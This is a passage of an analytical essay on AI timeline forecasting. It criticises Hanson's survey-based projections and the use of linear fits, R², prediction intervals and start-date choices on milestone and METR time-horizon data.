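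### Why Hanson trusts the veterans

In *AI Impacts' Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson accepted that AI researchers usually give dates 40 or 50 years away when asked directly, but he thought those answers less reliable than his own survey. He explained this with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think about something distant and abstract, such as "AI in general", they rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. A researcher who has worked on one problem for twenty years remembers what didn't work, and Hanson considered that memory a better basis for projection.

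It is a reasonable argument for asking about concrete problems. But someone who knows which obstacles remain may still not know how long they will take to overcome, particularly if one new technique removes several at once. Hanson expected such jumps to be rare. He argued that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, and that citations to academic papers show the same pattern in every field. On this view, large surprises should mostly average out over a long period.

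Hanson also thought that people were repeating an old mistake. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalled that an earlier boom had persuaded him to leave a physics doctorate for AI, and argued that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data had accompanied most previous booms too. In the 2019 interview, he qualified his forecast by saying that past experience is relevant only while the problems, tools, people and incentives in the field remain similar.

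### The objection from computing power

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that the 372-year forecast has an absurd consequence. Past progress did not come from the passage of time alone. In the twenty years before Hanson's survey, the computation available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold. Anyone who extends past progress at the same rate should therefore extend the growth that accompanied it. Xu's calculation goes as follows:

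1. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. After 372 years it is more than 10⁵ times as large, and so is the amount people can spend on one training run, the computation that produces a model from data.
2. The price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years. After 372 years, the same money buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much.
3. Together, these trends multiply the computation available for a training run by about 10⁵³.
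4. GPT-3, a leading language model when Xu was writing, took about 10²³ operations to train. A training run at the end of the period could therefore use about 10⁷⁶.

Xu acknowledged that growth on this scale would exceed physical limits. The calculation is meant to show how much computation the forecast implies is necessary. That amount is far more than evolution plausibly used to produce human brains, and more than conventional computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Since evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, engineers should not need vastly more computation to do the same.

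Xu concluded that perceived progress must speed up as inputs grow, with the last few tenfold increases in computation adding more than the early ones. Chimpanzees, for example, appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time and more than 90% of the growth in brain size, but most people would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities at well below 90% of the way to human level. An expert who says 5% may then be like the investor from the previous section, who is much closer to her goal in years than in dollars.

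This is a strong argument against 2392. It is weaker against the 142-year forecast, for which Xu's assumptions give about 10⁴³ operations. Xu called that figure more arguable but still extremely high, because it would mean that engineers, who can design things deliberately, needed about as much computation as evolution did.

Xu's assumptions are also conservative about spending. For several years, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, much faster than the economy, and nobody could sustain that for thirty years. The shorter forecasts have a similar problem because they extend progress that researchers observed during this unsustainable growth. Xu expected progress to accelerate anyway as machines approached human ability, but a more cautious reader could expect it to slow once spending growth slows.

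Computing power may not be the bottleneck. If nobody would know how to build a general intelligence even with unlimited computation, finding the ideas could take most of the remaining time, and a comparison of operations would miss the main difficulty. This is possible, but evolution produced general intelligence without researchers, which is some reason to doubt it.

Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he has suggested that better algorithms depend on better hardware. Researchers may have plenty of decent ideas they can't explore until computers are fast enough. He has also tied AI progress directly to economic growth. If the world economy doubles every fifteen years, it doubles twenty times in three centuries. He reasoned that if ems arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the last ten doublings would take only ten months.

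Hanson therefore seems to accept that progress follows growth in inputs. This makes his position consistent, but he must then either accept an enormous computing requirement or give up the idea that each equal step in inputs brings an equal step toward human level. It also means his forecast of "two to four centuries" holds only if inputs grow at their old pace. Xu sent Hanson a draft and received no response.

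### What happened in the subfields

Each straight line implies a position for 2026, so the lines can already be compared with events. Mitchell's answer implies that analogical reasoning has by then covered 8.5% of the distance from where it stood in 1992. Cardie's implies 33% for language processing, and Dollar's implies less than 2% for robotic grasping.

Mitchell studied analogy with puzzles about strings of letters. In one, "a" changes to "ab", and the solver must decide what "z" changes to. By about 2023, a critic of Hanson's method had given an OpenAI language model ten puzzles of this type, and it solved nine. On the puzzle above it answered "zb", but the critic thought the intended answer was "zy", since the alphabet has no letter after "z". Leading models have improved considerably since then.

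Ten puzzles are a small test, and because they come from a public list, some may have been in the model's training data. Letter strings are also a narrow form of analogy, so machines could solve them all and still be worse than people at finding useful comparisons between two legal cases, for example. Even so, it is hard to believe that machines would do so well on the field's standard puzzles if the field were barely a tenth of the way to human level.

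Language processing has diverged even more clearly from its trend line. The same critic struggled to name a language task on which models still performed below human level. That assessment was too generous at the time, as the later failure to write exactly 269 words shows, but such tasks would have been easy to find if the field were only a third of the way to human ability.

Progress in robotic grasping is harder to judge. The critic thought that it had covered at least another 10% of the distance in a decade and might be near human level in simulation. Grasping is much harder in real homes, and robots still fail at most of the household tasks in the 2026 AI Index, although those tasks require more than a good grip. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reported that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects jobs in manufacturing and construction to take longer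 to automate, partly because of the limitations of robotics. Dollar was right that his subfield had a very long way to go, but he had also noticed it accelerating, and a straight line through his answer assumes a constant pace.

The experts' rough ranking has therefore held up better than the dates. Cardie put language much further along than Dollar put grasping, and language did get close to human level first. The dates probably failed because Hanson's condition of a similar regime no longer held. He published his estimate in August 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet contest and deep learning began to displace older methods. His first respondents were describing the two decades before that change. In 2019 Hanson still saw no break with the past. He thought AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, was a jump no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

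### Hanson's later date

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E had appeared, Hanson gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI. He said his uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" that it would not arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on that. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he wrote more loosely of an economic transition "in the next few centuries".

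The year 2150 is more than 40 years before the earliest date that answers of 5 to 10% imply. Xu's objection also largely doesn't apply to 2150, because at the same growth rates, a training run that year could use about 10⁴² operations, less than the amount Xu associated with evolution.

Hanson supported 2150 with a different indicator, the share of the world's payments that goes to AI instead of to people or other machines. He considered that share very low and said it was rising very slowly. But according to the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), he lost a bet that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The loss shows that payments to AI could grow faster than he had wagered, though it is weak evidence about a date in the next century and doesn't test the survey method.

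## Why a good linear fit proves little with milestone data

Each of Hanson's lines had only two points, so nobody could check whether the data followed a straight line. A chart with more points allows that check, and the usual summary is *R*², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. With milestone data, a high *R*² gives very little support to either the Fit premise or Error, although it seems to support Fit directly and Error because the misses around the line are small.

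### One invented example

Suppose someone drew up a list of 20 tasks in 1950 and never changed it. These invented figures give the share of the list on which machines match humans:

| Year | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 60% |

The mean year is 1990 and the mean share is 25%. The straight line comes from four steps:

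1. Multiply each year's distance from 1990 by its share and add the results: (−30 × 5) + (−20 × 10) + … + (30 × 60) = 2,300.
2. Square the distances from 1990 and add them. This sum, *S*xx, is 2,800.
3. Divide 2,300 by 2,800 to get the slope, 0.821 percentage points a year.
4. Divide the 75 points between 25% and 100% by the slope. The answer is 91.3 years after 1990, or about 2081.

The squared differences between the shares and their mean add up to 2,100, and those between the shares and the line's predictions add up to 211. *R*² is therefore 1 − 211/2,100, or 0.90.

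Fitting an exponential curve takes the same steps, but with the natural logarithm of each share. The mean logarithm is 2.952 and the slope is 0.03805 a year, so the share grows by 3.9% a year and doubles about every 18 years. The logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so the curve reaches 100% (4.605 − 2.952)/0.03805 = 43.4 years after 1990, or about 2033. *R*² is 0.975, which isn't strictly comparable with the straight line's 0.90 because it measures the fit to the logarithms. But the exponential also fits the original percentages better than the line does, accounting for 98% of their variation.

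Both fits would look respectable in a magazine, and their crossing dates are 48 years apart.

The line's errors also follow a pattern: the shares lie above the line in 1960 and 1970, below it from 1980 to 2010, and ten points above it in 2020, as they would if the true path curved upward. *R*² can't show this curve because it sums the squared errors regardless of their order. The line's forecast for 2030 is 58%, which is impossible if machines keep the abilities they have gained, because they had already reached 60% in 2020.

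### The margin around the line

The standard formula for a prediction interval, as given in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, is

*ŷ* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*xx).

Here *ŷ* is the line's value in year *x*, *n* is the number of points, and *x̄* is the mean year. The typical miss, *s*, is √(211/5), or 6.5 percentage points. The divisor is five because fitting the line to the seven points means estimating two numbers, its height and its slope. The multiplier *t* depends on how sure the forecaster wants to be and on the number of points. For 95% confidence and seven points, it is 2.57.

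Each term under the square root is a separate source of error. The 1 stands for the scatter of a new value around the true line, which would remain even if the forecaster knew that line perfectly. The term 1/*n* covers uncertainty about the line's height at the mean year. The last term covers uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with distance from the mean year because a small error in the slope adds up each year. If the slope is wrong by 0.1 points a year, the line is wrong by one point in 2000 and by nine in 2081. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Prediction Intervals* notes that the last two terms come close to zero in a large sample, but this fit has only seven points.

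| Year | Line | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 25% | 7% to 43% |
| 2020 | 50% | 29% to 70% |
| 2050 | 74% | 48% to 100% |
| 2081 | 100% | 66% to 134% |
| 2144 | 152% | 100% to 203% |

These are intervals for the share in a given year, but the trend-line argument needs an interval for the year in which the share reaches 100%. Statisticians call this inverse prediction. NIST's *Single-Use Calibration Intervals* explains the method, which is to find the years in which the ends of the prediction interval reach the chosen value. In the table, the upper end reaches 100% in about 2050 and the lower end in about 2144. For exact answers, let *d* be the number of years after 1990 and solve

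(75 − 0.821*d*)² = 2.57² × 6.49² × (1 + 1/7 + *d*²/2,800).

The solutions are about 59.7 and 154.5 years. The interval extends further after the central date (63 years) than before it (31 years) because the margin grows with distance from the data.

With noisier data, the interval can split into two separate ranges or cover every possible value, according to JMP's *Inverse Prediction with Confidence Limits*. This happens when the data can't rule out a flat line, which would never reach the threshold.

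Even the well-behaved 90% interval runs from about 2055 to 2125. That is far too wide for a confident projection, which here means 90% probability within ten years.

The straight line's interval is also too narrow, because it covers only the errors a forecaster would make if the true path were straight. The exponential's date, 2033, lies outside it. The same calculation on the logarithms gives the exponential a 95% interval of about 2022 to 2048, which excludes the line's date, 2081. The two intervals don't overlap, so at least one must miss the true date, and we can't tell which from either calculation.

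According to Penn State, the formula requires a linear relationship, independent and normally distributed errors with equal variance, and a new *x* within the scope of the model. A crossing date 61 years after the last observation seems to violate the last condition. The formula is still useful as a minimum width for the interval. If the interval is decades wide even when every assumption holds, doubts about the assumptions are hardly a reason to narrow it. A realistic margin would also have to account for how far off past technology forecasts have been.

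### Running totals

A running count of milestones can only rise or stay level, so it tends to fit a rising line well whatever the underlying pace is doing. Three more invented series show how little *R*² then reveals:

| New milestones in each decade | Running count | *R*² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 18, 22, 25, 27, 28 | 0.94 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 | 0.96 |
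| 6, 1, 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 11, 13, 18, 19, 22 | 0.98 |

In the top row, progress is slowing toward a stop, yet the fit is better than the 0.90 in the main example. That row's trend line rises by 3.5 milestones a decade, although the last decade had only one.

Economists have long known about this problem. *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) examined random walks, which are running totals of random steps that are as likely to go down as up. A random walk has no trend, but regressing it on time gives an *R*² of around 0.44, however long the series is. The usual statistical tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend, and a standard correction for correlated errors only partly helps. A count of milestones should fit a straight line even better than a random walk does, because the count never goes down.

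Running totals also make intervals too narrow. The formula assumes independent errors, but a late or missing milestone lowers every later total until the compiler adds it. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, seven points contain about as much information about their average as three independent ones.

Epidemiologists had this problem during the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared published estimates of how many people one infected person would infect early in the outbreak. The typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative cases than in models that used separate counts, such as weekly ones. This comparison covers only 16 estimates from different research teams, so the counting method may not explain the whole gap. But *Spatiotemporal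 Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level* confirms that most early models used cumulative national figures and ignored the correlation this creates. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warned that common modelling practices can cause both large errors and great overconfidence, which makes the errors hard to notice.

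A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by analysing the gains in each period instead of the total. In the main example, the gains since 1960 are 5, 5, 5, 10, 5 and 25 points a decade. Machines would need another eighty years to match humans on the remaining 40% of the list at five points a decade, but sixteen years at 25 points. The forecast therefore depends on whether the last decade was a fluke or a new pace, and a smooth running total tends to hide that question.

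### Few points and disputed dates

Real series often have little more data than the invented one. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* covered 3,765 benchmarks, and only about half had results from at least three points in time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time-horizon trend, used 12 frontier models released over six years.

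With so few points, the choice of points matters a lot. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to the end of 2030. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons for 10 of the 32 models in the data, those whose names contain "gpt". This rule leaves out OpenAI's o1 and o3 but keeps GPT-2, which strongly affects the slope because it is the only one of the ten from before 2022. The chart also shows the other 22 models, so readers can judge how typical the ten are.

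Milestones have a further problem, which is that people disagree about when they happened, as they can with chess. One task in the invented list is worth five percentage points. Suppose critics reject three of the five matches recorded between 2010 and 2020, perhaps because the machines had help or because the human opponents were weak. The share for 2020 falls from 60% to 45%, and the results change as follows:

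| Share in 2020 | Line: *R*² | Line: crossing date | Exponential: *R*² | Exponential: crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 | 2081 | 0.975 | 2033 |
| 45% | 0.98 | 2107 | 0.96 | 2038 |

The line now fits better than the exponential, and its crossing date is 26 years later. So a dispute about three tasks can decide which curve looks right. The line's *R*² also rises as its date moves, which is a good reason not to use *R*² to judge the date's reliability.

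Fixing the task list in advance reduces bias in the choice of tasks, but it doesn't add more decades of data, settle what counts as a match, or make the tasks representative of human work. The invented list was fixed in advance, and its two curves still differ by 48 years.

### Tasks that machines haven't matched

Estimating how long tasks take from a list of past successes leaves out the tasks that have taken longest, because machines haven't matched humans on them yet.

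Survival analysis deals with this directly. Statisticians first developed it to estimate lifespans when some of the people in the data are still alive. The same problem arose with running times in *SATzilla* (2011), a system that chooses among programs for solving logic problems, because its developers had to stop some runs before the program finished. They had compared dropping the unfinished runs, treating them as if they had finished when stopped, and using the stopping time as a lower bound on the true running time. The last approach was the best they knew of.

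The choice makes a large difference to the average for the invented list. If we count from 1950 and date each match at the end of its decade, the twelve matched tasks took 51 years on average. Counting the other eight as matched in 2020 raises the average to 58.5 years. Both figures are too low, because those eight tasks will take longer than 70 years. In the simplest survival model, every unmatched task has the same constant chance of being matched each year. The average time is then the total number of years the twenty tasks went unmatched, 1,170, divided by the twelve matches, which gives 97.5 years.

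That model also gives a date by which machines would match humans on the whole list. With eight tasks left, the average wait for the next match is 97.5/8 years, then 97.5/7 years, and so on. These waits add up to 265 years, so the last match would come in about 2285.

That date isn't credible either. Machines matched five of the twelve tasks in the last decade, so a constant chance fits the data badly. A model with a rising chance would give an earlier date, but the forecaster would have to decide how fast the chance rises and whether it rises for the hardest tasks too. Survival models handle the unmatched tasks properly, but they still need an assumption about the future pace, and they can't account for tasks missing from the list.

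### A share cannot exceed 100%

A share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a rising straight line or exponential must eventually be wrong. In the example, the line is below zero before 1960 and reaches 115% in 2100. The exponential fails sooner, with a value of 128% in 2040.

The 100% limit alone doesn't refute 2081, because the line only has to work until it reaches that limit. Progress could be perfectly steady until machines had matched the last task. But the limit makes a slowdown near the top a serious possibility, especially if the last tasks are the hardest. The 2022 survey of benchmarks found a group of 378 in which scores came close to their ceiling very early and then grew little. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects on saturation. A test with a maximum score may therefore be a poor measure for a trend that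 has to cover several decades.

The usual remedy is a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 100% can be fitted by replacing each share *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and drawing a straight line through the results. For the invented data, *R*² on this scale is 0.975, the same as the exponential's on its own scale. The logistic curve reaches 90% in 2060, 95% in 2075 and 99% in 2108, but never 100%. Someone who wants a crossing date must therefore decide whether a lower share, such as 95% of tasks, is enough, which is a question about the Threshold premise.

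The problem is much worse if the height of the ceiling is unknown. The METR paper reported an *R*² of at least 0.96 for exponential growth and poor fits for a straight line and a hyperbola. It did not rely on a logistic curve because the early part of one looks very similar to an exponential. It argued that predicting whether or when growth will plateau is essentially impossible without evidence of levelling off.

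Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. METR had minimized errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while their own curve minimized errors in the time horizon itself, which was also how they scored both curves. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, and said that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

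Later data count against Ge and colleagues' early turning point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduced METR's chart up to Claude Mythos in May 2026 and still described the growth as exponential. But Ge and colleagues also had a second model, with separate curves for the basic abilities of language models and for their trained reasoning. Its forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flatten, while METR's keep rising, so data up to May can hardly distinguish between the two.

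The choice among S-shaped curves also matters. *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets* tried four growth curves on Ebola cases and found that the best one differed from country to country. Uncertainty about which curve to use increased the standard error of the estimated turning point. Epidemiologists at least know that an outbreak ends, whereas someone plotting time horizons can't be sure that they will level off.

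### Tests on held-back data

A fairer way to compare curves is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which predicts the hidden points best. This penalizes a complicated curve that merely fits the noise.

Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. METR's usual method assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and got better predictions. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so lengthening a task from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

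This is good evidence about how to measure time horizons, but it doesn't test the trend over time. They didn't use release dates in their statistical models or dispute the exponential growth. Testing a predicted crossing date requires withholding the data from the latest years and predicting it from the earlier data. Seven points allow only a few such tests, all over short periods. The curve that predicts best ten years ahead may not be the most accurate sixty years ahead.

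### Nvidia's revenue

The choice of curve also largely determines the result of a real forecast with much better data than most milestone lists. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) considers using the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, as a proxy for the automation of remote work. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter, so the figures are frequent and comparable, and they are measured in equal units, dollars.

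To set the threshold, he estimated how much people earn from work they could do remotely. In the United States this comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. He multiplied that by four to cover the whole world, getting about $30 trillion, then reduced it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years. But Erdil thought that growth since early 2023 had been linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He considered a timeline of centuries clearly too pessimistic and unbroken exponential growth unrealistic. His own forecast assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% with every doubling.

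If revenue needs seven more doublings and the next one takes a year, all seven will take seven years at a constant growth rate. They will take 26 years if the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, and 127 years if it falls by half, as in linear growth.

Newer results fit the geometric curve better so far. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives $57 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. Annualized revenue rose from $228 billion to $463 billion, while Erdil's linear pace would have taken it to only $308 billion.

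One more year of excellent data has made the linear forecast much shorter, but the two forecasts remain far apart. Revenue will reach $20 trillion in a little over five years if it keeps growing by 103% a year, but will need about 83 years if it keeps growing by last year's dollar amount.

Even the right curve would not settle the original question. In a comment on Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, not the work that AI does. This is a serious objection to using revenue as the axis, since companies can buy chips for years before they automate anything. The threshold is also doubtful, because it depends on the assumption that Nvidia would earn about as much as the workers do now.

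### When a straight line is reasonable

A straight line can still be a sensible forecasting tool. It works best over short periods, when plausible curves have had little time to separate. The two models of time horizons agreed for more than half a year after the last AI model in the data, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference to a forecast over that period. How long a forecast can safely run depends on the curves, since the choice between two of them hardly matters while they differ by less than the ordinary scatter of the data.

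The scale must also keep the same meaning along the line. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that even a carefully measured quantity can fail this requirement.

Finally, steady growth should have a known cause, like the fixed return in Mark Xu's example of the investor. The cause can also show how long the growth will last. In the discussion of Erdil's essay, a commenter attributed the rapid growth in AI computing to chip manufacturers switching capacity from other customers to AI companies. If this is right, growth should slow when little capacity is left to switch, which the commenter expected to happen between 2027 and 2033.

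Translated's editing times come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The unit is clear, and the straight line and the constant-percentage curve are still close together three years after the last reported figure. The cause of the steady fall is less certain, but either is reasonable for forecasting the next year or two. The invented task list is a much worse candidate. Its straight line is already ten points too low in 2020, so even a forecast for 2021 would be better if it started from the latest observation.

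## How the start date changes the answer

The straight line through all seven points of the invented task list reaches 100% in 2081. But nothing about the list requires the fit to begin in 1960. A forecaster could reasonably say that the computers of 1960 have too little in common with today's to tell us anything about the future, and drop the early points. These are the results for five possible start dates:

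| Data from | Points | Slope (percentage points a year) | *R*² | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 2081 |
| 1970 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 2073 |
| 1980 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 2065 |
| 1990 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 2056 |
| 2000 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 2049 |

Each decade the forecaster drops from the start of the data makes the crossing date seven to nine years earlier. *R*² hardly changes, so it gives no reason to prefer one start date over another.

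The end date of the window also matters. In 2010, a forecaster would have had only the first six points. The line through them has an *R*² of 0.98, the highest in the example, and crosses 100% in about 2117, with a 95% interval of roughly 2096 to 2146. It predicts a share of 41% for 2020, with an interval of 35% to 47%, but the actual share was 60%. Adding that one observation moves the crossing date 36 years earlier, to about 2081, which is outside the old interval.

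The three-point line uses only recent data, but its slope is very uncertain. The estimate is 1.5 percentage points a year, with a 95% interval from −5.8 to 8.8. That interval includes zero, so we can't rule out that the share has stopped rising.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time-horizon series has the same sensitivity to the start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170, and gave the time in which the time horizon doubles for three windows:

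| Data from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not test any models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the new trend since 2019 still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 more doublings. Those take about 25 months at the rate since 2019 (early 2028), 16 months at the rate since 2023 (June 2027), and 11 months at the rate since 2024 (January 2027).

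METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both of the other values. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary with a completely new set of tasks, but not with a different start date. Changing the tasks can have a large effect when an old model is at the edge of the window. METR's new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, both at the start of the 2023 window, from 8.5 and 5.4 minutes to about 3.5 minutes each. Together with higher estimates for recent models, this shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, while the doubling time since 2019 didn't change.

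These doubling times predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a regularization mistake, an error in its statistical model, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Thompson reported METR's estimate of more than 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, before the fix. The correction seems to have had little effect on the trend. Poleg's *Old/New* uses a METR results file that runs to April 2026 and gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

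The starting point of 12 hours is much less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. At the doubling time since 2023, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working month in 6 months if it started from 66 hours, and in 22 months if it started from 5. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact.

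Newer measurements have not settled this. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a working month is more than three doublings beyond that. METR (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as "now nearly saturated" in its February progress report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult. The fastest line should be easy to test because it reaches a working month in January 2027, but METR would need longer tasks to do so.

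The doubling time is robust to errors in measuring human performance. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the series to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The time horizons changed considerably, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time. By comparison, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 55%.

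### What could justify a start date

A forecaster needs a reason for choosing the start date that doesn't depend on the date the line predicts. The best reason is a real change in how people build or fund the systems, because data from before the change describe a different process. The forecaster should name the change before fitting the line.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the trend of computing performance around the Second World War, with much faster growth afterwards. Engineers at the time were replacing mechanical calculators with electronic machines. Historians would recognise that change without Nordhaus's data, and it affected every later computer. Someone extending the trend in computing power therefore has a strong case for starting in the 1940s.

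A more recent break is harder to assess. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models on a single scale, much like the one Ho and colleagues built. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a break in the index to April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster. Epoch AI separately analyzed four measures, found a clear acceleration in several of them, and linked it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models are a plausible cause because the training method was new. But OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released it that December, both after the break.

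METR's data suggest a later change. In the estimates Lee lists, the time horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1, then about every four months until GPT-5 in August 2025, and every three months from then until Claude Opus 4.6. These few noisy estimates can't date a break precisely, but a later change fits an explanation based on reasoning models better than one in April does.

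The scale probably doesn't explain the acceleration either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve on which difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so even a small gain in ability should have carried models quickly through that range. But models spent most of the slow period between GPT-4 and o1 in that range. The later acceleration would look even larger if progress were measured by difficulty.

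### Searching for a break

If a forecaster finds a break by trying many dates on the same data, the evidence for it will look stronger than it is. Suppose the true trend never changed, and a test at one date chosen in advance has a 5% chance of finding a break anyway. If tests at ten dates were independent, the chance of finding at least one break would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. The search also exaggerates the size of the change, because it favours the date where random ups and downs make the trends before and after look most different.

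The invented list shows how convincing a break can look. If a forecaster lets the line bend once and tests the bend at each decade, the line fits best with the bend at 2010. The bend raises *R*² from 0.90 to 0.995 and brings the crossing date forward from 2081 to about 2036. But the rate after the bend, 2.5 points a year, depends entirely on the 60% recorded for 2020. If critics reject three of the matches from that decade, as in the earlier example, the 2020 share falls to 45%, the rate after the bend falls to about 1 point a year, and the crossing date moves to about 2072.

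A forecaster can guard against this by using a stricter test that accounts for the search, looking for the same break in data not used to find it, or waiting to see whether the new rate lasts. Epoch's other measures help a little, though many of the same AI models probably appear in all of them.

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

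thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), pointed out that the public models alone allowed another reading. They could show a single jump with the model Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, there were only three models better than any the public had seen.

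METR also had evidence besides the curve. Rodriguez reported that METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Such a change could justify a start date in October 2025, at least for Anthropic's models. But Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

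### Long windows and short ones

A trend line fitted to several decades of data averages over fast and slow periods, including the AI winters of the mid-1970s and late 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed. Defenders of long windows can repeat Hanson's point about earlier booms and add that a forecast reaching decades ahead should allow for another winter. Opponents can answer that a line through 1960 and 1980 partly measures the progress of methods that researchers have since abandoned. Both arguments have merit, and the choice depends partly on how far ahead the forecast goes. The possibility of a slow decade hardly affects a forecast for next year, but anyone who uses two years of data to predict 2060 is assuming that no such decade will occur.

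A short window describes current methods better, but it has fewer points and may capture only a temporary burst of growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January estimates, notes that the first sign of faster growth in METR's series rested on six data points. The later estimates confirmed the faster growth, but the post still predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and they can't keep doing that once the share is large. If this explains the faster growth, the 89-day doubling time is accurate but describes a temporary phase.

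A trend line that starts in 2024 may also be right for software but not for nursing. Epoch warned that programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

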